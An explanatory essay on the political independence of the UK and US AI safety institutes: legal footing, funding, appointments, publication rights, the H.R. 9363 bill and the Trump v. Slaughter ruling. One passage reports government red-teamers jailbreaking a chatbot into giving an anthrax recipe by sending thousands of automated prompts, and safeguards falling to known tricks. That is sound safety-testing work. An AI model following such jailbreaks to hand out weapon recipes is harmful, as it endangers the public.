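# Political sponsorship and the independence of government AI safety advisers

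## What these advisory bodies are and what independence means

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI systems and reports on what they can do and what harm they might cause. The United Kingdom and the United States both set one up in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies, as The Indian Express reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In both the UK and the US, the head of government and a minister created the institute without legislation, so their successors can rename it, move it, give it other work or replace its leaders without a legislative vote. People who mostly agree that governments need such testers disagree about how much this power matters and what to do about it.

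A technical advisory body is a group of specialists, inside government or attached to it, who test, measure or assess evidence and report to decision-makers. AI safety institutes are one kind. A body's political sponsor is the minister, department, head of government or legislature that creates, funds, hosts or protects it. Most bodies have several sponsors, and these may want different things. In the US, for example, the president ordered the institute's creation, a department hosts it and Congress votes on its funding.

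### Testers, regulators and personal advisers

A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. An AI safety institute tests AI systems and sometimes publishes the results, but it does not prescribe standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts this with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards.

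Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who was a senior adviser at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the institute made no law, policy or regulation and existed to inform the policymakers who might. He often worried that outsiders would mistake it for an agency that certified models as safe, when its staff ran a narrow range of tests on a few specific risks and did not assess a model's ordinary uses. The British body began with a similar role. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, it "is not a regulator and will not make government policy". The exception among the early institutes is the European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network but also enforces the EU's AI Act, as the Centre for Future Generations stressed in *The global AI safety institute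 network, explained*.

A body's mandate is the set of tasks that a law, an executive order or a minister has given it. Its authority is what it can require of others, such as handing over information, waiting for its review or acting on its advice. The US institute has a broad mandate, which includes managing agreements with AI companies, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. But it has almost no authority. As Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

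A November 2026 bill would give the National Security Agency authority over the release of AI models. As MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the agency access to their most powerful models before release, and could generally release them only if they carried out its recommendations. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, by contrast, provides for companies to offer access for up to 30 days and expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance.

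A minister's personal adviser is one person, whom the minister chooses and trusts, and who advises on strategy and politics as well as risk. The adviser has no laboratory to support the advice, and nobody expects it to be published. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the British prime minister's Adviser on AI and the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Her work as adviser covered the public sector, national security and economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both posts gave her a short route to the prime minister for test results, but it probably also made it hard for outsiders to know whether the prime minister was hearing a measurement or an opinion.

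### How an institute does its work

The staff are mostly technical, and governments have to compete with AI companies for them. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, reports more than 100 technical staff and describes itself as a startup inside government. Its staff include people from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The US institute started much smaller. Reich estimated he was about the fifth person to join. Stanford lent him to the government free of charge, under an American law that lets outside organisations pay for people to work as federal employees.

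The staff can test a model before release only if its developer gives them access. Companies do this under voluntary agreements and may withdraw the access. The American agreements grew out of talks in 2023 between the Biden administration and the chief executives of the main AI companies. In August 2024 the US institute signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their public release (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings.

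Reich, who took no part in the talks, thought they had been easy because the arrangement served the companies. A developer whose model has been through government tests can say that it is not grading its own homework, and may be in a stronger position on liability if something later goes badly wrong. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, made a similar argument on the public's behalf, telling the New York Times that companies cannot be left to mark their own homework.

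The weakness is that access lasts only as long as the company's goodwill, and it may also depend on the US government's. In autumn 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review was over. The UK institute wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to one model, Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

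The tests are of two broad kinds. Some are attempts to break a model's safeguards. In one session that reporters watched in London, four specialists asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Other tests measure ability. In November 2024 the US institute published its evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Staff compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. They found that it was more capable than its predecessor in every area and that publicly known tricks could defeat its safeguards.

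Results then go to up to three audiences. The company usually hears first and tries to fix the faults. Officials and security agencies hear what the model could do if misused. The public hears if the institute publishes. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from general release, and the UK institute published findings within six days. None of these reports can stop a company from releasing a model.

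### Two foundings without a statute

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023. A week later his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee and described the change as moving an existing taskforce into "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The taskforce's safety research and testing went to the new institute. Its other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building national capability, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

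Calling the institute "permanent" could mislead, because a later government can replace the policy paper that founded it. The minister presented that paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. It set out what the government intended but did not ask Parliament to enact anything. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, a change set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

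The United States founded its AI safety institute within days of Britain founding its own. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it while in Britain for the first AI safety summit, and the Commerce Department placed it within its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department did so "at the direction of President Biden", according to its *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, partly to carry out duties under his executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute continued, and has since changed its name twice, most recently to CAISSI.

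In the US, one law authorizes a programme and caps its spending, and a separate yearly law appropriates the money. Reich said in March 2025 that Congress had never authorized or funded the institute, and that it ran on "couch change" in the Commerce budget. By 2026 it had an appropriation but still no authorizing law. A House committee advanced a bill to give it one on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither institute began with statutory footing, meaning an act of the legislature that establishes a body and lists its tasks, and that a minister alone cannot undo.

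### Five things a body can be independent in

In November 2026 ABC News called the US institute "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in a story about officials there having to report informally to the White House. A body can be called independent despite such an arrangement because the word covers several freedoms. Here it means freedom from the sponsor's direction over five things, and a body may be free in some of them but not others.

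| Part | What it settles | A sign that the body has it | A sign that the body has lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Who can abolish the body or redefine its tasks | An act of the legislature names it and lists its tasks | A minister closes it or rewrites its remit by announcement |
| Money | Who sets the budget, and for how long | It has funds for several years that its host cannot divert | The sponsor cuts or delays funds after an unwelcome finding |
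| Appointments | Who picks and removes the leaders | The head serves a fixed term and can lose the post only for stated causes | The sponsor removes the head without giving a cause |
| Choice of questions | Who decides what to study | Staff test for risks that the sponsor would rather leave alone | A minister takes a subject off the list |
| Publication | Who decides what others may read, and when | Reports come out on the body's own timetable, awkward ones included | Finished reports stay in the drawer on the sponsor's orders |

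Some signs are stronger evidence than others. A minister's choice of an institute's first leaders, such as Raimondo's, proves little, because somebody had to choose them. A sudden dismissal is stronger evidence. Changes of remit can be ambiguous. In February 2025 the British technology secretary renamed the UK institute and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, but insisted that its work would not change, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. If that was right, he used his power over which questions the institute studies but changed few of them.

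A body can also lose one freedom and keep working. According to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, but the testing continued. An observer would have had to look at both the institute's testing and its publications to see what had changed.

All five parts concern the sponsor. An institute could be independent of its minister in all five and still depend on AI companies for the models it tests.

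### Being free and being heeded

Independence is different from influence, which is the extent to which people with power act differently because of the advice. Suppose that testers find that a new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computers. If the testers are independent and influential, they publish their findings, and the health minister has hospitals patch their systems before the model is released. Independent testers without influence publish the same report, but no minister reads it. If the testers are controlled but influential, they may not publish, but their director briefs the prime minister, who acts that afternoon. The public never learns why, or what the director left out. If they are controlled and have no influence, their report is never published, and other people make the decision without using it.

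The US institute was close to that last case in mid-2026. Its staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government took it offline through export controls, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little bearing on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. The UK institute had no more legal protection but, by Transformer's account, had considerably more influence across government. In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it took the letter and a cyberattack on a government department to get Burnham seriously interested in AI. The attack may have mattered more than the letter. Still,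 the comparison shows that the lack of a statute cannot by itself explain why a government ignores its testers. The UK institute also had more money, more staff and closer ties to the centre of government, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

### Where the views part

People disagree most openly about how close advisers should be to political leaders. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US institute to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to the decisions. Supporters of such moves expect more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that someone will change or play down the findings to suit the technology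 industry. Both could be right about the same office, so it matters a good deal whether advisers who move closer to the president keep the right to publish.

Advisory bodies also differ in whether they are established by law. Brookings urged Congress to authorize the institute permanently, and Transformer argued that codifying its role would help insulate it from political pressure and make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. But a statute can guarantee that a body legally exists and still let politicians control its yearly appropriation, the director's job and the release of reports.

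People disagree about the effect of a sponsor's control over funding. It may bias testers' conclusions, or it may only limit how many models they can examine and how thoroughly. Those limits are easier to see in a budget, while bias is very hard to detect because there is no record of the studies that nobody dared to propose.

An institute that publicly contradicts a minister will still need that minister's attention soon afterwards. Supporters of statutory protection expect it to keep the institute in place until the minister's anger passes. Others, who put more trust in good relationships with ministers, reply that advisers who keep their posts still cannot do their jobs if no minister will speak to them.

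## The view that independence must be written into law

Supporters of a statute argue that a minister can easily undo what a minister has set up. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made this argument in late 2024, when it asked Congress to authorize the US AI Safety Institute. Congress did not, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the institute a new name and new priorities. On this view, the merits of those priorities hardly matter, because a minister chose them alone and the next minister can drop them the same way.

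Supporters also worry about staff. Someone who can test an advanced model can usually earn far more at an AI company, and may not give that up to join an office that could close after the next election. Transformer wrote that the stability of a law might help the US institute attract talent. This is plausible, but the record so far offers little support for it. By Transformer's account, the institute already has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The UK institute has also recruited well, and neither is established by statute. Perhaps a law matters more for keeping staff than for hiring the first of them.

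The argument about published findings is stronger. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious faults in three, and the minister holds back those three reports. The public sees seven favourable reports, just as it would if the institute had tested only seven models and found nothing wrong. Readers who know that a minister can do this have reason to discount even accurate reports. A statute would remove much of this doubt if it included a duty to publish, or at least to list every test, but would not reduce it otherwise.

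### Tying a successor's hands

Political scientists use the theory of credible commitment to explain why a politician would give up control on purpose. Governments make promises that they later have reasons to break. For example, a government that wants companies to build a telephone network promises to let them charge enough to recover the cost. Once the cables are in the ground, the government can win votes by forcing prices down. The companies foresee this and don't build. They have more reason to believe the promise if the government lets a regulator that it cannot easily overrule set the prices.

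Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, developed this argument about European regulators. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) he distinguished an agent, who carries out the sponsor's wishes, from a trustee, who receives a power and uses it independently. A sponsor who wants its promises to be believed needs a trustee, because an obedient agent will break them as soon as the sponsor wants to. Elections make the problem worse, since one government's promise does not bind the next.

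Fabrizio Gilardi tested the theory on Western European regulators in *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (2008). He treated the fear of losing office as a separate motive, because politicians who expect their opponents to take over may insulate an agency to make its policy harder for them to reverse. He found that regulators tended to have more formal independence in the industries where governments most needed to reassure investors.

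The theory only partly fits an AI safety institute. The regulators Majone and Gilardi write about set prices and grant licences, so politicians who make them independent give up control of those decisions. An institute that only tests AI systems makes no such decisions, so a government can promise at most that someone will look for dangers and that the public will hear what they find.

Legal independence can be worth something even to a body with no power over policy. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes the economic forecasts that the Treasury once made for itself. It cannot set taxes, but an act of 2011 obliges it to publish, and a chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to dismiss its chair. The government has reason to respect this arrangement because investors can charge it more to borrow if they think it is hiding something. It's less clear who would punish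 a government for hiding a test of an AI model. AI companies are probably the most likely to, since they supply their models voluntarily and can stop, but their main worry is that the government will disclose too much.

### The American bill, clause by clause

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish the US institute in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The table uses the text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the committee voted. According to Modern Action, which tracks legislation, the committee amended the bill further when approving it, so some wording may have changed.

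| Subject | What the bill would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Commerce Secretary must set up the centre inside NIST within 60 days | The law expires after five years |
| Director | The Secretary must appoint a qualified director within three months | The director has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, and the Senate has no vote |
| Staff | The Secretary may hire up to 15 experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules | The Secretary decides how many other staff the centre needs |
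| Testing | The director must evaluate advanced American systems and those of foreign adversaries | Officials decide which systems are advanced enough to count, and the director may add others |
| Company agreements | The director must set up a process for voluntary tests, classified or not | Companies decide whether to take part |
| Company information | The centre may not publish it without consent, and no government may use it to regulate the company's related activity | The company may give or refuse consent |
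| Publication | Reports go through NIST's own review where practicable | The director may publish an evaluation or keep it private |
| Access to the White House | The director must have a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes | The other participants may ignore the advice |
| Reports to Congress | The Secretary must report every year to one committee in each chamber | The reports need not include the results of individual tests |
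| Authority | The director gains no power to make rules or enforce them | |

The bill would do most to protect the institute's legal existence. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to close the centre, or to stop it testing American models, would first have to ask Congress to change the law. The institute's choice of questions would also be better protected, at least on paper, because the director could test any AI system he or she considered relevant. But the institute would lose these protections after five years unless Congress renewed the law.

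H.R. 9363 changes very little about appointments. It would not have prevented the White House from removing Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he took over the institute.

The publication clause lets the director decide whether to publish, so a Secretary who ordered a halt to all reports, as the administration did in June 2026, would be taking over a decision that Congress had assigned to someone else. However, the Secretary appoints the director and could replace them, so a director who wants to keep the job will probably ask before publishing anything awkward.

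Companies would get firmer promises than the public. The centre could not release a company's information without the company's consent, and even state and local governments could not use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. This is credible commitment much as Majone described it, and it makes sense because the centre depends on companies for access. But the consent rule could also limit what the centre publishes, since a report on a model's weaknesses will often draw on material supplied by the developer, who could refuse to let the centre publish it.

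Two other provisions might help the institute's findings reach policymakers. Officials gave its evaluations little weight when they restricted Anthropic's models in 2026. Under the bill, its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could write directly to the National Security Council. The yearly report would also have to assess new AI capabilities that bear on national security, including those the director expects in the coming years. Congress would therefore receive an assessment even in a year when the centre published nothing. But the Secretary would send the report and could presumably tone it down.

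### Moving the institute out of NIST

Transformer described H.R. 9363 as calling for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. In the June text, the study is optional. The Secretary "may" carry one out and must send any such study to Congress. It would consider moving the institute to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have talked of going further and moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. They see a possible conflict between Commerce's mission to promote economic growth and the institute's concern with safety.

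In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that the Commerce Secretary set up the centre directly (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Their discussion draft does not name NIST as the host, and treats NIST's laboratories as organisations for the centre to collaborate with. The relocated centre would also license the private auditors whom AI developers would have to employ, although, according to Transformer, developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. H.R. 8516, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would instead leave it to the director of NIST to set up the centre, and only if Congress had provided the money.

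Leaving NIST probably would not make the institute more independent of its sponsor. The institute would stay in the same department and lose a layer of management between its director and the Secretary. NIST also has established procedures for reviewing publications, which a director can cite when a minister asks for changes. The better argument for the move is that a body that licenses auditors has authority AI companies cannot ignore, and would fit poorly in an agency whose AI standards are voluntary.

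### The bill after the midterms

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026. It had five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, and the committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the cap on experts because, Roll Call reported, he did not yet know the right number. In late August PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, another legislative tracker, still listed the bill as in committee.

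In September 2024 the same committee passed a similar bill, but it never became law. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lack of agreement in committee does not seem to be the obstacle to passing such a law.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so H.R. 9363 will very probably have to be reintroduced. It will compete with more ambitious plans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes some of these, including NIST-led model testing, which Senator Mark Warner proposed, and an independent AI safety agency, which Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would instead assign mandatory reviews to the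 National Security Agency.

The partnership behind the earlier proposals may also be breaking up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting another joint bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

Gilardi's theory suggests that the new majority has a motive to act, since it distrusts the president who controls the institute. But that president can veto any bill that loosens his control. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes.

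### British proposals

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. No such act followed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, also argued in 2024 that the institute and Britain's regulators needed legal powers to examine models and hold back unsafe ones. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation in September 2026.

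These proposals do not separate authority from independence. A law could force companies to hand over their models and still let a minister dismiss the institute's head at will. Kyle's plan came closest to addressing both.

A protective statute would be easier to write in Britain than in the United States, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. It would also be easier to repeal, because a British government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons and no Parliament can bind the next. The statute would protect the advisers' independence mostly by making a minister argue for any change in public and win a vote, whereas today a minister can make the change by announcing it.

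### What the Supreme Court left

American supporters of writing independence into law face a constitutional objection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Federal law allowed him to do so only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told her that her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal six to three on 29 June 2026.

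The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress may not protect officials who exercise executive power from dismissal by the president. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the president alone, that officials who exercise it act on his behalf, and that voters cannot fairly hold him responsible for people he cannot remove. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will. On the same day, the court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

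The ruling's reach is uncertain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. But the director of a testing centre differs from Slaughter, whose commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. H.R. 9363 would deny the director any regulatory or enforcement power.

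The court expressly declined to define the limits of executive power. It also cited an older case that had set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A lawyer could argue that testing models and reporting on them is work of that kind. The government's lawyers would reply that the older case concerned work done to help Congress, and that a centre inside the Commerce Department is under the president's general control.

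Congress might also be able to protect the institute's director with a fixed term. Earlier rulings let it restrict the removal of some lesser officials whom department heads appoint. But the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* put those rulings in question without deciding the matter, so nobody drafting a bill could count on a fixed term surviving in court.

Those who want the institute to be both protected and powerful therefore face an awkward choice. The less authority it has, the stronger the argument that Congress may protect its director from dismissal. If Congress let it license auditors or block a model's release, its work would look much more like Slaughter's, and the president could almost certainly dismiss the director.

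Congress could avoid the problem by employing its own testers. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes a passage in which the court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. The president would have no control over testers in such a body, but Congress could still close it, as it did its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off funding. Roberts said of commissions that shielding their officials from the president tends to leave them more dependent on Congress.

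### Safeguards other than tenure

Some supporters of a statute reply that their case never rested on protection from dismissal alone. Such protection covers whoever holds the post, good or bad. Justice Gorsuch recalled in his concurring opinion that William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 decision, seems to have got his job more through loyalty to the Republican party than through expertise. Gorsuch also noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had generally kept its independence even though its statute contains no formal protection against removal. Custom had protected that independence, at least until this ruling.

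Other safeguards remain available. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an appointee, and that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to prescribe general procedures for agencies. Congress could require the institute to publish each evaluation within a set time, the director to report directly to Congress, and the president to explain any dismissal. These duties might also survive if the court found the law's removal clause unconstitutional, because its practice has been to strike out only that clause.

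None of this stops a president from dismissing a director. In 2025 the US health secretary dismissed a whole committee of vaccine advisers, although several federal laws relied on its recommendations. A new director could also comply with a duty to publish while testing only what is unlikely to embarrass anyone. Reports to Congress are less useful when Congress has little interest in reading them. That interest will be high in 2027, when Democrats who have promised investigations take over the committees, but it may fade when one party again holds both Congress and the White House.

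Still, a duty to publish would address the problem of the seven favourable reports, which a fixed term for the director would not. Adding this duty to H.R. 9363 would mean changing "may" to "shall" in the publication clause, with exceptions for classified results and trade secrets. *Slaughter* probably does not bar this change.

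## The view that advisers should work close to elected leaders

People who want advisers to work close to elected leaders usually begin with the risk that an institute with full legal protection may still write reports that no minister reads. They argue that advice matters only if it reaches decision-makers before they decide, so direct access to a prime minister or president is worth more than a statute. Many also make a separate argument from democratic legitimacy, that elected leaders ought to control such bodies. On this view, voters can remove ministers but not experts, so ministers should set an institute's remit and answer for it.

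A person can accept either argument and reject the other. A security official may want a trusted tester in the president's office but care little about voters. A strict believer in democratic accountability may want ministers to control an institute even if the ministers ignore all its findings.

### What a direct line gave the British taskforce

The best practical evidence for the argument from influence comes from the taskforce that became the UK institute. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak surprised them by turning the conversation to risks, and got each of them to agree that British officials could test new models before release. No other country had such an agreement. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped design the taskforce, told TIME that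 governments had protocols for communicating with each other but had lacked any for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to imagine a middle-ranking official creating that channel in an afternoon, as a prime minister could.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him an initial £100 million and the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

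In the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) progress report, Hogarth described his first 11 weeks. When he arrived, the technology department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. By September his team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Downing Street released Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to become the taskforce's director, and Downing Street's data scientists helped to arrange computing power. The deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined the advisory board.

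Hogarth had reason to present his own work well, but much of his account is easy to check. It also includes things that a prime minister can provide quickly and a statute cannot. The account shows that a leader's support helps to build an institute, but not whether ministers then act on the findings. The taskforce had few findings in September 2023.

Sunak's support also had limits. The companies had promised "early or priority access", but nobody in government knew exactly what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request and, TIME reported, concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more. Sunak lost the general election in the summer of 2024, which left the institute without the leader who had taken the most interest in it.

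In October 2026 a White House official made a similar argument for moving the US institute's leaders, blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The reasoning is plausible, because a company may release a model within weeks of giving testers access, and a report that has to pass through an agency and a department could arrive too late. But the official was defending a change that would give the White House more control, so the explanation needs some support from other sources.

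### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Research on scientific advice provides some of that support. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, asked why decision-makers so often fail to use science that experts produce for them. They studied water management on the American Great Plains, forecasts of El Niño, international farming research and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They concluded that people use information only if they see three qualities in it:

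- **Salience** is relevance to a choice that the user actually faces, at a time when the user can still make it.
- **Credibility** is whether the user believes that the work meets scientific standards.
- **Legitimacy** is whether the user thinks the process was fair and took account of the interests and concerns of the people it affects.

Legitimacy in this sense does not depend directly on elections, so a panel of unelected scientists can have it even when an elected minister's panel does not.

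Each quality has a threshold, and high scores on two do not make up for failure on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, was good science with too little salience. It was written for the governments that had signed the international convention on biological diversity, but they had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen and largely ignored it.

The same team's *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) is the best-known statement of the framework. *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning the public about eruptions, reports that the framework is based on more than 30 case studies. Researchers have also applied it to bodies more like an AI safety institute, as in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*.

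The framework gives one reason for closeness, which is that testers who talk to ministers are more likely to learn which decisions are coming and when. But Cash and colleagues also found that the three qualities can conflict. Involving decision-makers makes experts more likely to ask the right questions, but it can also make the science look politically biased. Isolating the experts has the opposite effects. An institute director who works closely with the president may therefore gain the president's attention but lose the trust of the companies, foreign governments and opposition politicians who also read the institute's work.

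The research is better at explaining why wanted advice goes unused than at predicting what a sponsor will do with unwanted advice. In the water and weather cases, users mostly wanted the information. A minister who receives an embarrassing test result may understand its relevance but not want anyone else to.

### Who answers to the voters

In an interview quoted in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Sunak said that checking AI companies' work "is the job of democratic institutions". Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, told TIME that governments were really the only legitimate source of decisions about AI systems. Both were arguing against leaving these decisions to companies. But Leung and her colleagues are also unelected, so the same principle can justify a minister's control over them. Chief Justice Roberts relied on similar reasoning in *Trump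 v. Slaughter*.

Paul Winfree, who had worked on budget and domestic policy in Trump's first White House, used the principle to argue against the US institute in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, published in National Review in October 2024. AI companies had just asked Congress to write the institute into law. Winfree answered that the institute was unlawful because Congress had never created or funded it. He claimed that the Biden administration had paid for it with $10 million meant for upgrading government technology, and that it also seemed to be benefiting from $337 million taken from a programme to connect rural households to broadband. He saw the companies' support as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules in ways that harm everyone else, and he urged Congress to refuse their request.

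Winfree was right that Congress had not authorized the institute. Rob Reich, who had worked there, said the same in March 2025. The lack of authorization alone does not make an office unlawful, because a department can usually set one up to do work that existing law allows. Winfree did not examine what the law allowed NIST to do. He also called the institute a regulator, though it could not make rules.

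His complaint about money raises a better legal question, since American agencies have to spend funds on the purposes Congress provided them for. But the larger of his two figures is hard to believe. In January 2025 TIME reported that the UK institute's £100 million budget was around ten times that of the US institute, which puts the American budget at about $13 million.

Winfree's remedy also fits badly with his diagnosis. If the problem is that Congress never approved the institute, an act of Congress would solve it. He opposed such an act because the companies wanted it, but that objection concerns the companies' influence and would apply even if the institute had a perfect legal basis. More generally, the democratic argument does not settle which elected people should be in charge, since members of Congress answer to voters just as the president does. Supporters of a statute can therefore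 claim democratic legitimacy for it, perhaps with more reason than a minister can for founding or reshaping an institute by announcement.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting under the president's direction, announced a new purpose for the institute. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its staff would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign models, help companies write voluntary standards, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

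Lutnick published these priorities under his own name, so voters who dislike them know whom to blame, as supporters of the democratic argument want. His decision itself was less clear. Carvao (2025) found his language somewhat contradictory, because he promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and not to let such standards limit innovators. An advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, in a statement included in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, treated the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. When staff have to interpret an ambiguous instruction, they exercise some of the discretion that was meant for the minister.

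### Directing questions and directing answers

Elections give ministers a good claim to decide which dangers the public should pay to investigate, so a minister can reasonably tell testers to study cyberattacks. That claim does not extend to telling testers to report that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, because elections do not make ministers better judges of whether a model can write a working computer virus.

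This division can work in practice. Cash and colleagues describe a long-running project in southwest Nebraska, where farmers draw their water from a shrinking aquifer. Farmers and state officials asked what would happen if the authorities capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built models to answer these questions, and the federal scientists relied on peer review to keep their work credible. The manager of the local water district and a farming adviser carried questions and results between the two groups. Both were accountable to people on each side, which made it harder for either side to see them as serving only the other.

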